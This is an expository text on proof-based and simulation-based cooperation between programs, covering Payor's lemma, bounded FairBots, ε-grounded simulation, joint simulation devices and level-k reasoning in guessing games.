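With three or more agents, each could cooperate if it can prove that all the others do. This works, but the proof requires one agent to reason about what a second can prove about a third, and so on. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2023) gives a simpler rule for groups, based on a lemma by James Payor.

Let x be the statement that everyone in the group cooperates. Call the group reliable if □x → x, that is, if a proof that everyone cooperates would be enough to make everyone cooperate. Under Critch's rule, each agent cooperates if it can prove that the group is reliable. When all of them follow the rule, the group as a whole satisfies □(□x → x) → x, which is all that Payor's lemma requires:

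If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

| Line | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⊢ x → (□x → x) | If everyone cooperates, the group is reliable. (If x is true, so is "if anything, then x".) |
| 2 | ⊢ □x → □(□x → x) | If there is a proof that everyone cooperates, there is a proof that the group is reliable. This follows from line 1 by necessitation and distributivity. |
| 3 | ⊢ □(□x → x) → x | If there is a proof that the group is reliable, everyone cooperates. This is the rule the agents follow. |
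| 4 | ⊢ □x → x | The group is reliable, from lines 2 and 3. |
| 5 | ⊢ □(□x → x) | There is a proof that the group is reliable, namely lines 1 to 4. |
| 6 | ⊢ x | Everyone cooperates, from lines 3 and 5. |

The proof needs no self-referring sentence like ψ. Critch says it takes about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 if Löb's theorem is proved first. The agents can use different proof systems, as long as each system includes PA and □ stands for what all of them can prove.

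Löb's theorem can still show that the rule is safe. Let x be the statement that every member cooperates. Suppose the agents share one proof system and cooperate only if they can prove that the group is reliable, meaning □x → x. If any member defects, x is false and has no proof. By Löb's theorem, □x → x then has no proof either, so everyone else defects too.

*Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (Payor, 2023) describes an even shorter route for two agents. A cooperates exactly when it can prove that if A cooperates, B does. B cooperates if it can prove that A cooperates. Since A acts only on proofs, whenever A cooperates there is a proof that it does, and so B cooperates. This establishes "if A cooperates, B does", which is what A needed to prove. The drawback is that B has to know that A never cooperates without a proof.

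Later posts examine how much the two approaches differ. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) calls □x belief and □(□x → x) trust. Trust implies belief by Löb's theorem, and belief implies trust by line 2 of Payor's proof, so the two are equivalent for PA. *Is there only one FairBot?* similarly observes that Payor's condition for cooperating is another way of defining FairBot. Payor's lemma therefore gives a simpler explanation of why such programs cooperate, but doesn't change how they behave.

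*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) offers a more intuitive reading of Payor's condition, in which an agent in effect imagines its opponent on the assumption that there is a proof that the agent cooperates. The imagined opponent already knows what the agent will do, so the imagining can stop at depth 1. A PrudentBot built this way might also imagine its opponent given a proof that PrudentBot defects, and would then not need DefectBot. It is unclear whether this PrudentBot would cooperate with a copy of itself.

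The Kripke frames in the title are diagrams of possible worlds joined by arrows, in which □x holds at a world if x holds at every world its arrows reach. A comment under Critch's post uses them for a short proof of the lemma. Suppose x fails at some world. By line 3, □(□x → x) also fails there, so an arrow leads to a second world where □x holds and x fails. Since x fails at the second world, the same step gives an arrow from there to a third world where x fails. This contradicts □x at the second world.

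### When agents are not certain

The difference between Löb and Payor begins to matter when agents reason with probabilities instead of proofs. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) lets □x mean that x has a probability above some fixed number, say 0.9. Distributivity then fails, because if "if x then y" and x each have probability 0.91, y might have a probability of only 0.82. Löb's proof depends on distributivity, so it no longer works.

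Payor's proof uses distributivity only once, in line 2, where it is applied to an implication already proved. If PA proves "if y then z", then z must be at least as likely as y, so whenever y has probability above 0.9, z does too. The other steps need only the assumption that whatever has a proof has probability 1. So the lemma holds for probabilities, given these two assumptions.

The two assumptions are consistent with each other, but the post's example of this assigns probability 1 to every statement, including the false ones. The post did not show that they remain consistent when the other laws of probability are added, in a language where a sentence can refer to its own probability. More than two years later, *Comparing Payor & Löb* still had no general procedure for an uncertain agent to make decisions using the lemma.

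### Proofs of limited length

Against DefectBot, FairBot's search never ends, because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Critch's bounded version, FairBotₖ, always gives an answer because it checks only proofs of up to k symbols and defects if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates. Critch counts symbols rather than lines because even a three-line proof can contain a line too long for any computer to store.

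Löb's theorem then needs a bounded version too. Write □[n] φ for the statement that φ has a proof of at most n symbols. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Critch's theorem, which appeared as a preprint in 2016 and in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019, says roughly:

If ⊢ for all k, □[f(k)] p(k) → p(k), then there is a threshold K such that ⊢ for all k > K, p(k).

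If p(k) is the statement that two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate, the first condition follows from their code, so the copies cooperate whenever k is large enough. Critch calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, with an allowance for longer searches against opponents with longer code. Any two fair programs cooperate if both have large enough budgets, even if the programs and their budgets differ.

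Nobody has worked out how large the proof-search budget must be to guarantee cooperation. Levine lists a related question as an open problem, asking how long the shortest proof of P might have to be, given a proof of □P → P that is k symbols long. A programmer could use a modest bound with explicit constants to set the budget. Until there is one, the theorem guarantees cooperation only above an unknown threshold, which might be far beyond any real computer. Levine suggests starting with experiments that run bounded searches in a weak proof system and record the smallest budget at which two given programs cooperate.

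Levine's statement of the problem also mentions a "repaired cooperation argument" but does not explain what was wrong with the original. Critch assumed that the system can internally verify a proof of ℓ symbols with another proof whose length is proportional to ℓ. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, in which the length grows as a polynomial in ℓ of degree 16. This is enough because the argument applies the bound only to proofs that are very short compared with k.

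They also wrote the whole argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. An earlier Lean project, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026), covered nine programs, and its automated pipeline found proofs for 40 of the 45 possible pairings. The newer project has about 159,000 lines, most of which AI agents wrote over about two months. Well over half of those lines are for proving the step that Critch had assumed. There is therefore no longer any doubt that bounded FairBots cooperate with each other above some threshold.

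The checking also turned up a mistake in an example from Critch, Dennis and Russell. They had described a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection, and said that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues show that, given a large enough budget, it defects against everyone. If the program proves "If I cooperate, you defect", it defects, and the statement is trivially true because the program doesn't cooperate. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, as with mutual cooperation between two FairBots, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

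PrudentBot fares worse than FairBot when proof length is limited. Its second test often requires a proof that some other program's search fails, and such a proof can be longer than the limit allows. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a variant of the Liar program. It looks for a proof of up to k symbols that it defects, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, the program would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So the search fails and the program defects, but no proof of k symbols or fewer can show that it does.

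The extra length such proofs need beyond k is related to an unsolved problem in logic. For any n, PA can prove that no proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction, since only finitely many need checking. Logicians don't know whether about n symbols are always enough for this proof, so nobody can yet say whether a bounded PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot or with its own copy. PA+1 avoided the difficulty by assuming that PA is consistent, but Duclaux and colleagues point out that bounded programs have no stronger system to use, only a larger budget. Of the 78 pairings among the twelve main programs in the Lean project, 69 have definite answers and the other 9 depend on the same question.

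Duclaux and colleagues then used these results to simulate evolution. They started 1,000 populations with random mixtures of eight of the programs, including FairBot and CooperateBot, and let programs with higher payoffs become more common. Mutual defection was a possible equilibrium, but if the proofs in question do not fit the budget, all 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation, and FairBot survived in every one. If the proofs do fit, 959 populations ended in full cooperation. This is encouraging about which equilibrium would emerge, though eight programs picked by researchers may not represent the others that could appear.

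### What the agents have to know

FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use different proof systems. Barasz and colleagues show that it is enough for the two systems to share a core in which Löb's argument works and which can prove that both systems contain it. The systems may even contradict each other. For example, a FairBot that uses PA+1 will cooperate with one that uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. This is a big improvement on CliqueBot for civilizations A and B, because they are much more likely to share arithmetic than the exact text of a program.

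Other proof-based agents are more sensitive to differences between them. *Comparing Payor & Löb* considers agents that search for the action with the best provable consequences. It warns that a small difference in the strength of their proof systems can decide whether they cooperate, even if each would trust the other's system. Agents might instead use logics designed to avoid Löb's theorem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) develops such logics, but leaves open whether agents that use them would cooperate.

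A larger difficulty is that a proof about B's behavior has to start from B's code, which A has never seen. Duclaux and colleagues model agents with partial information. Each program receives a set of probabilities for which program it is facing, and cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with have a high enough total probability. If it requires 50%, full cooperation becomes possible once the agents' information removes about 14% of their uncertainty about which program they face. If it requires 80%, the figure is 48%, and if it requires certainty, full cooperation is possible only with complete information. These figures are for information about how programs behave, and those for information about their code are somewhat different. But FairBot's guarantee no longer holds, because an agent that acts on probabilities can be wrong about its opponent and get 0.

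They also prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other observes, the only stable outcomes where each player makes a definite move are those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Taken at face value, this result applies to A and B because no signal passes between them, so B could switch to keeping its star without changing A's information.

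The theorem assumes that B can change its program while A's stays the same. Someone who accepts Rapoport's argument would deny this for sufficiently similar agents, because whatever leads B to switch would also lead A to switch. Their similarity would then link A's choice to B's, as reading the other agent's code does for FairBot. Critch's *Acausal normalcy* (2023) suggests that distant agents would write arguments about each other instead of running nested simulations, but an argument about B still needs premises about B, and A would have to get them from general knowledge of what civilizations are like.

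Cooper and colleagues object that even with the opponent's code, proving anything about what it will do may be difficult or impossible if the opponent is something like a large neural network. FairBot defects whenever it finds no proof, so it would defect against such an opponent however cooperative the opponent was. Levine mentions logical induction, a way to form expectations without a proof. It prices unproved mathematical statements as if they were stocks, so that no efficient trader with limited risk can make unlimited profits. An agent could use the price of "my opponent cooperates" as a probability, but it would lose the certainty that Löb's argument depends on. Cooper and colleagues return to simulation instead, because an agent can run a program without understanding it.

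## Ending nested simulations at random

Two Copycats never finish because each always runs the other before it acts. Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot is Copycat with one addition, a small probability ε of cooperating without looking at the opponent:

```
program GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return cooperate
    otherwise:
        move = run opponent(GroundedFairBot)
        return move
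```

Despite its name, this program doesn't search for proofs. When it plays a copy of itself, the first program usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. At each level, this chain of simulations ends with probability ε, so it reaches depth n with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ and continues forever with probability zero. If ε is 0.1, the average depth is 9, and the chain reaches depth 50 about once in 200 games.

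The innermost program cooperates, the program simulating it copies that move, and so on up to the real program at depth 0. So the two programs always cooperate, even though each takes the random step only occasionally. Oesterheld (2022) points out in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that only one of them needs the random step. An ordinary Copycat that plays GroundedFairBot also halts and cooperates.

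The random step also settles which outcome occurs. Let x be the probability that each program cooperates. For two Copycats, the only requirement is x = x, which is why mutual cooperation and mutual defection were both consistent. For two GroundedFairBots, the requirement is

x = ε + (1 − ε)x

and the only solution is x = 1, however small ε is. If the random step were to defect instead, the only solution would be x = 0. The same equation applies if the agents get each other's probabilities from a reflective oracle instead of a simulation. A and B would then both cooperate even if they had different oracles, which was a serious problem for Copycats.

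### What a defector can gain

The random step gives something away to a program that always defects. That program gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of

4ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε

Cooperating earns 3, so defecting is no better as long as ε is at most 2/3. Defecting only some of the time doesn't help. A program that cooperates with probability c faces an opponent that cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, so its average payoff is 1 + 3ε + c(2 − 3ε). When ε is below 2/3, this rises with c, so always cooperating is best. Two GroundedFairBots therefore form a program equilibrium. This calculation assumes that a program behaves the same in simulation as in reality, which holds here because it receives the same input in both.

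GroundedFairBot averages 1 − ε against a defector, slightly less than the 1 it would get by always defecting. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chain of simulations longer.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat in a repeated game. The deepest simulation is like the first round, in which tit for tat cooperates, and each level above it is like a later round, in which tit for tat copies the opponent's last move. Other strategies for repeated games can become programs in the same way if they depend only on the opponent's last move, and Oesterheld proves that they keep properties such as how far an opponent can exploit them. This condition excludes grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever, and "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and switches if the opponent defected.

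Like FairBot, GroundedFairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which it could exploit. Oesterheld told Filan that this may be less of a mistake than it looks, because an opponent might choose at random from a list of programs. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that defects against CooperateBot then loses the second program's cooperation. Filan objected that most things an agent meets, such as a water bottle, have no strategy, and that people submit badly written programs to tournaments. Oesterheld agreed that a tournament entry should try to exploit such programs.

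This is hard to do by simulation, though. GroundedFairBot would need to determine whether its opponent would still cooperate if GroundedFairBot defected. It could run the opponent against a different program that defects, but the opponent might not respond to that program as it would to GroundedFairBot.

### Simulating agents and proving agents

A and B might end the regress in different ways. If A runs simulations and B searches for proofs, they can still cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues describe simulation and proof as closely related, since a simulation that finishes proves what the program does.

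Suppose FairBot plays GroundedFairBot. Oesterheld's argument has three steps:

- If FairBot cooperates, so does GroundedFairBot, because it either cooperates at once or copies FairBot.
- If PA proves that GroundedFairBot cooperates, FairBot cooperates. This is how FairBot works.
- So if PA proves that GroundedFairBot cooperates, GroundedFairBot does cooperate. PA can prove this conditional statement from the two programs' code, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove that GroundedFairBot cooperates.

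FairBot finds this proof and cooperates, and GroundedFairBot cooperates too. For a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, the first step of the argument is enough, and Löb's theorem isn't needed.

PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that defect against DefectBot, but GroundedFairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. If PrudentBot requires that defection to be certain, it defects against GroundedFairBot, which then cooperates only with probability ε. With ε at 0.1, PrudentBot's average payoff is 1.3 and GroundedFairBot's is 0.9, while mutual cooperation would give each of them 3. Oesterheld fixes this by having PrudentBot require only that its opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε and ε is at most 2/3, then any two of these four kinds of program cooperate, and each pair is an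 equilibrium.

These results assume that the proof searches have no length limit. With a limit, the unsolved problem about proof lengths described above affects PrudentBot. CliqueBot still defects against all four programs, and they defect against it, except when GroundedFairBot cooperates at random.

### Why three players are harder

With three players, the obvious program cooperates immediately with probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates both opponents and cooperates if they both do. Cooper and colleagues show that this program usually fails to halt. Each simulation starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average, which is 1.8 when ε is 0.1. At that rate, the expected number of simulations ten levels down is about 357.

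Some branches do end, but all of them have to end before the real program can act. Let f be the probability that a program halts. It halts at once with probability ε, and otherwise it halts only if both of its simulations do:

f = ε + (1 − ε)f²

This equation has two solutions, f = 1 and f = ε/(1 − ε). To see which is right when ε is 0.1, we can calculate the probability that the program halts without going deeper than a given level. It is 0.1 for depth 0, 0.109 for depth 1 and about 0.1107 for depth 2, and it keeps rising toward 1/9 but never passes it. So the program halts in only one game out of nine, and in nine-tenths of those games it takes the random step immediately.

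A smaller ε makes the program less likely to halt. At 0.01, the probability of halting is 1/99. The program is certain to halt only if ε is at least 1/2, but then it cooperates without simulating anyone at least half the time. With ten opponents, ε would have to be at least 0.9. Even with only two players, the same problem rules out grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift, because both strategies need more than one simulation.

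Sometimes one simulation is enough. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player either gives everyone 1, including itself, or keeps 2. Each program cooperates at once with probability ε, and otherwise picks one of the other two players at random and copies it. Now suppose player 1 defects with probability q. Players 2 and 3 may pick up the defection from player 1 or from each other, so each defects with some probability d, where

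d = ((1 − ε)/2)q + ((1 − ε)/2)d

which gives d = q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε). Player 1 gains q by defecting and loses 2d because the others cooperate less often. The loss is at least as large as the gain when ε is at most 1/3, so cooperation is stable.

This works because defecting punishes everyone, so nobody needs to know who defected first. In another of their games, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives 3 to each of the three players, or defect and keep 8. Player 1 can fine either of them, which moves 3 from that player to the other. A defector gains 5, so deterring defection takes both the fine and the loss of the other player's cooperation, which is worth another 3. But if player 1 simulates player 2 and finds a defection, player 2 may only have been responding to a defection by player 3 in a deeper simulation. Fining player 2 would then reward player 3 for defecting. Cooper and colleagues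 show that no rule based on a single simulation solves this problem.

### Choosing the depth in advance

In the three-player tree, each simulation decides separately when to stop. Cooper and colleagues instead have all the programs read the same random sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, which determines the depth before any simulation begins:

```
program SharedSequenceBot(others, sequence):
    T = how many numbers come before the first one below ε
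    for t = 1 to T:
        shorter = sequence without its first (T + 1 - t) numbers
        round[t] = every player's move when run with shorter
    return strategy(round[1], ..., round[T])
```

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.87, 0.04. Three numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so T is 3. The program first runs all the players, including itself, with the first three numbers removed. Their sequence starts with 0.04, so they act immediately. Their moves are round 1. The program then runs everyone with two numbers removed to get round 2, and with one number removed to get round 3. The real moves are round 4. Every program uses the same sequence, so no branch goes deeper than three levels. Many of the simulations are duplicates, and caching their results keeps the expected running time finite.

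Each program now has a complete record of the earlier rounds, which shows who defected first. It can follow any strategy for a repeated game, including grim trigger. A simulated program's input does not show whether there will be more rounds, just as players in a repeated game may not know which round is the last.

Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs can sustain almost all the payoffs that CliqueBots can, as well as payoffs that the players can reach only by coordinating their moves through shared random signals. The one extra condition is that each player must get strictly more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems, and a similar one holds for ordinary repeated games.

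The scheme requires a lot of coordination. If the players choose different values of ε, the programs still halt, but the players are no longer playing a repeated game and the theorem doesn't apply. The programs also have to punish anyone who makes random choices privately, because a private coin toss could come up differently in a simulation and in reality. Oesterheld told Filan that this could be awkward for a player who has to choose a password. The player would have to generate it from the public sequence, so everyone could work it out, and only the threat of punishment would stop the others from using it.

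### Without a shared sequence

If the players have no common source of randomness, each program can draw its own random sequence and pass it to the programs it simulates. The programs still halt, but different players may simulate very different rounds. For example, punishing Alice might work only if two other players both do it. The first player simulates a round in which Alice defects and the second player punishes her, so the first player punishes her too. But the second player simulates a round in which everyone cooperates, so it cooperates and the punishment fails.

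Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces to share. Each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer:

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If one hires a lawyer and the others cooperate, the one who hired the lawyer gets 9 and the others get 10.
- If two or more hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does.
- Otherwise, if anyone defects, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets 0. (If only one pirate defects, that pirate gets 14 and the rest of the gold falls in the sea.)

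With a shared sequence, the pirates can all cooperate, because if one defects in an earlier round, the other two can both hire lawyers and limit the defector's payoff to 9.

With private sequences, suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4. Each of the other two sees a defection in its own simulation with probability at most 3/4, independently of what pirate 1 really does. If each hires a lawyer when it sees a defection, both do so 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 gets 9. The rest of the time, pirate 1 gets 14 by defecting or 10 by cooperating, which averages 13. Its average over all cases is 10.75, so it gains by defecting. If the others respond by defecting, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66.

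Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, no program could make cooperation stable here if it only runs the other programs and doesn't read their code. CliqueBots could, because they compare code and don't need to catch a defection in a simulation.

Private sequences are enough for a folk theorem when each player's move adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoffs, whatever the others do. The theorem covers only payoffs that the players can reach by moving independently. The standard Prisoner's Dilemma and the game with fines both meet this condition. In the game with fines, each of the other players notices a defection with probability at least 1 − ε, so a defector gains 5 and loses at least 6(1 − ε) on average. Cooperation is therefore stable when ε is below 1/6.

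Programs can also do better by taking different roles. Suppose player 1 has 3 and can either keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it to 6. Player 2 can then be greedy and keep it all, or be fair and return 4. If player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money if the simulated player 2 is fair, player 2 can be greedy a quarter of the time and average 2.25, instead of the 2 it would get by always being fair. But if player 2's program doesn't simulate anyone, player 1 can safely run it twice and send the money only if it is fair both times. Being greedy a quarter of the time then earns player 2 only about 1.69.

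| Game | Cooperative outcome with a shared sequence | With private sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Stable | Stable |
| Game with fines | Stable | Stable |
| Sending money | Stable | Stable if only player 1 simulates |
| Three pirates | Stable | Cannot be stable for programs that only simulate |

### What strangers could use as a shared sequence

*Dicey Games* (2026), which studies games where only some players share each source of randomness, remarks that universal access to shared randomness is rarely realistic. Filan points out that even on Earth, it isn't obvious which of the many public sources of random numbers to use, or how to turn it into a test of whether a number is below ε. If two players use different sources, their randomness is in effect private.

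The sequence has to be one that nobody could know when choosing a program. The digits of π look random, and civilizations that have never been in contact could all calculate them. But a real program would receive the digits starting from the first, while simulated ones would receive them with some missing. A program could check for this and defect only in the real run.

Two civilizations that never exchange signals might use an irregularly flickering star as a shared source of randomness, if its light reaches both. They would have to independently pick the same star, the same starting moment and the same way of turning brightness into numbers. They would also have to commit to their programs before the light arrived.

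If A and B are the only players, they don't need this, because GroundedFairBot needs only a private coin. A larger group could also do without it if the values of the favors add, for example if a star is worth the same to A however many other stars A receives. But A still needs B's program, or a model that behaves like it.

### Recursive joint simulation

The agents could watch one simulation together instead of simulating each other separately. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) imagine a device that obtains both agents' code, simulates their encounter, and shows them the result before they act. They assume that only the real moves earn payoffs and that simulated agents care only about those payoffs.

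A single simulation does not change the outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that has watched the simulation knows that it is real and that its move can no longer affect the other agent's, so it defects whatever the simulation showed. The simulated agents then have no reason to cooperate for the sake of their real counterparts, because the real agents will defect anyway.

The device becomes useful if the simulated agents have access to it as well. To stop the simulations from going on forever, it runs each one only with probability s:

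```
function Play(A, B, s):
    with probability s:
        history = Play(A, B, s)
    otherwise:
        history = empty list
    moves = [A's move given history, B's move given history]
    return history followed by moves
```

The last pair of moves on the list is the real one. An agent that has watched five nested simulations could be real or part of a sixth simulation that another agent is watching.

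Kovarik and colleagues prove that this joint simulation is equivalent to a repeated game that continues with probability s after each round. The deepest simulation corresponds to round 1 and reality to the last round. Round k takes place with probability sᵏ⁻¹, so it has weight sᵏ⁻¹(1 − s) when payoffs are scaled by 1 − s, as is usual for such games. In the joint simulation, only the last pair of moves counts, and the probability that the kth pair is the last is also sᵏ⁻¹(1 − s). Whatever strategies the two players use, each player's average payoff is therefore the same in both games.

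Suppose both agents use grim trigger, cooperating unless one of the nested simulations showed a defection. An agent that has seen only cooperation considers defecting. With probability 1 − s it is real, and it gets 4 instead of 3. With probability s it is simulated, in which case the agents watching will defect and the real payoff will be 1 instead of 3. Cooperation is stable if

1 − s ≤ 2s

which means that s must be at least 1/3. No other strategy could make constant cooperation stable at a lower s, because the others can't hold a defector below 1. GroundedFairBot has the same threshold, since it simulates its opponent with probability 1 − ε and needs ε to be at most 2/3. (The calculation treats s as the agent's own probability of being in a simulation, which raises questions about how an agent should estimate its depth.)

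In a joint simulation, a simulated agent's defection causes the real agents to defect, so even a causal decision theorist has a reason to cooperate. Rapoport's argument for cooperation relies instead on similar players choosing alike. A shared random signal, like a traffic light that drivers follow, does not by itself give players a reason to cooperate, because defecting in a single Prisoner's Dilemma is better whatever the signal shows.

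Someone has to run the device. In Kovarik and colleagues' example, Alice and Bob each want to donate to a charity if the other does too, and they authorize a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on behalf of each. They send Cecile programs that take the results of the nested simulations and return an amount to donate. Such simple programs couldn't tell whether they were in a simulation. But if the programs had access to Alice's and Bob's bank accounts, Cecile would have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that cryptography might replace Cecile by letting the players run the simulation jointly, so that nobody learns anything if one of them cheats. A and B have neither a third party like Cecile nor a channel for running a joint computation. Cooper and colleagues' programs are roughly a version of the device that each player can run separately,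 but only if the players share a random sequence.

### Extortion can be stable too

Because of the equivalence with repeated games, there are bad equilibria as well as good ones. Mutual defection is still stable, and so are unfair bargains. For example, one agent might insist on defecting while the other cooperates whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by 10, and threaten to defect forever if the other refuses. If s is close to 1, the victim then averages about 2.7 and the extorter about 3.1. As with CliqueBots, the bargain could be far more lopsided, as long as the victim averages more than 1.

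Kovarik and colleagues expect joint simulation to help in practice, because players would have to agree to use the device and would do so only if they expected to gain. This limits the harm but doesn't make the bargain fair, since even the player who gets the worse deal does better than under mutual defection. Oesterheld told Filan that game theorists often see folk theorems as good news, but that he has "very mixed feelings", because they allow many outcomes barely better than the worst punishment. Filan added that having more equilibria makes it harder for players to settle on the same one. Oesterheld thinks it may help for agents to know less about each other. He points to work on agents who learn only how similar they are, where some results leave only good equilibria.

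## Stopping after a fixed number of levels

An agent can also decide in advance how many levels its model of the other agent will have. The innermost model then needs a way of choosing that involves no prediction, such as picking at random. The model around it makes the best reply to that choice, the next model out makes the best reply to that reply, and so on up to the real agent. Game theorists call this level-k reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't predict anyone, and a level-k player makes the best reply to an opponent that it assumes is at level k − 1. (Levels count outward from the innermost model, whereas depth counts inward from the real agent. A level-3 agent is itself at depth 0, and the level-0 player in its model is at depth 3.)

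### Guessing two thirds of the average

The standard example is a game in which each member of a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to two thirds of the average. Level-0 players pick at random, so their average is 50. A level-1 player therefore picks 33, a level-2 player 22 and a level-3 player 15. A level-k player picks 50 × (2/3)ᵏ. In the only Nash equilibrium, everyone picks 0. No finite level reaches 0, but a level-10 player already picks a number below 1.

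Nagel tried this in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995) with 67 people in four groups, for a prize of about $13 a round. In the first round nobody picked 0. The average was 36.7, so the best pick was about 25. Almost half the players chose numbers close to 33 or 22, and at most a tenth went to level 3 or beyond. Other groups aimed for half the average, and their choices similarly clustered around 25 and 12.5.

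Players might instead have started from 100 and ruled out numbers that could not win. Nobody should pick more than 67, so nobody should pick more than 44, and so on. To test this, Nagel had three more groups aim for four thirds of the average, where this reasoning rules nothing out. Their choices still clustered around 67 and 89, the first two levels when starting from 50.

Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each one. In the groups aiming for two thirds, the median choice had fallen to between 3 and 10 by the last round. Nagel argues that this was mostly not because players were reasoning more deeply. Measured from the previous round's average, the most common choice was two steps down in every round, although the share of players going three steps down rose from 12% to 25%. A simpler rule fits 73% of the changes between rounds: players who had aimed too high relative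 to the last average aimed lower next time, and those who had aimed too low aimed higher.

A choice of 22 also doesn't show that the player can't think further. A player who could work through ten levels but expected most others to stop after one would be right to pick about 22.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, allow for this. Their players expect a mixture of all the lower levels, in the correct proportions, and overlook only the people who think as far as they do or farther. The share of people at level k follows a Poisson distribution,

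f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

where τ is the average level. If τ is 1.5, then 22% of people are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and 19% higher up. In a large group, this gives quite different choices from plain level-k reasoning:

| Level | Choice if all others are one level lower | Choice if others are a mixture of lower levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
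| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| Very high | 0 | 22.3 |

In the right-hand column, someone who keeps thinking settles on a number close to the best pick for this group, while in the left-hand column further thinking eventually makes the choice worse.

Camerer and colleagues estimated τ for 24 sets of results from guessing games and found a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. The estimate was 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 1.6 for high school students, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. In one comparison, quadrupling the prize roughly doubled τ. Across 60 games of other kinds, the median was 1.55, and the model predicted behavior better than Nash equilibrium in all five data sets. The model failed badly in three games where people often chose the equilibrium move even though no number of steps leads to it.

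### When another level reverses the answer

The guessing game is forgiving, because each level changes the answer less than the one before. Matching pennies, whose only fixed point is a pair of fair coin tosses, is not. Suppose that a level-0 player shows heads. The first player wants the coins to match and the second wants them to differ:

| Level | First player shows | Second player shows |
|---|---|---|
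| 0 | Heads | Heads |
| 1 | Heads | Tails |
| 2 | Tails | Tails |
| 3 | Tails | Heads |
| 4 | Heads | Heads |

Each player's answer reverses every two levels, without end. Whoever thinks exactly one level further than the other wins, so no fixed depth wins against every opponent. A player can also think too far. For example, a first player at level 2 shows tails and loses to a level-0 opponent.

In some games, every added level reverses the player's choice. Camerer and colleagues describe a game in which each member of a crowd decides whether to enter a market. Entering pays 1 if there is room for everyone who enters and 0 if there isn't, while staying out pays 0.5. Suppose there is room for 40% of the crowd. Half the level-0 players enter, which is too many, so a level-1 player stays out. A level-2 player enters if they expect everyone else to stay out, a level-3 player stays out if they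 expect everyone else to enter, and so on.

Real crowds do much better than this. In experiments, the number of people who enter rises steadily with the room available, even though the players cannot talk to one another. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic". The mixture model offers an explanation, in which deeper thinkers take the places that shallower ones leave open. A crowd can therefore come close to an equilibrium that none of its members has worked out, but two civilizations are too few for this averaging to work.

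Stopping at a fixed level predicts a single outcome even when a game has several equilibria. Suppose a joint project pays each player 1 if everyone joins, but players who join get 0 if anyone stays out. Staying out pays a sure amount x, between 0 and 1. Everyone joining is an equilibrium, and so is everyone staying out. With two players, a level-1 player expects the other to join with probability 1/2, and so joins if x is below 1/2. With three, the chance that both of the others join is only 1/4, so a level-1 player joins only if x is below 1/4. Higher-level players make the same choice as level-1 players. This fits experiments in which larger groups more often end up with the safe but worse outcome.

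But the answer then depends on what level-0 players do, and Camerer and colleagues describe their assumption that these players choose at random as a placeholder. Experimenters can adjust that assumption to fit the people they study, but A would have to guess what B assumes about level-0 players and what B thinks A assumes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the guess makes no difference, because a player who makes best replies defects at every level above 0.

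### A planning agent with nested models

The players in these experiments choose a number or a move once, but an agent that acts repeatedly and learns as it goes has to keep its nested models up to date. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) shows how to build such an agent. It starts from a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard description of one agent acting in a world it cannot fully see. The agent in a POMDP keeps a probability for each possible state of the world, revises the probabilities after each observation, and takes the action with the best expected results.

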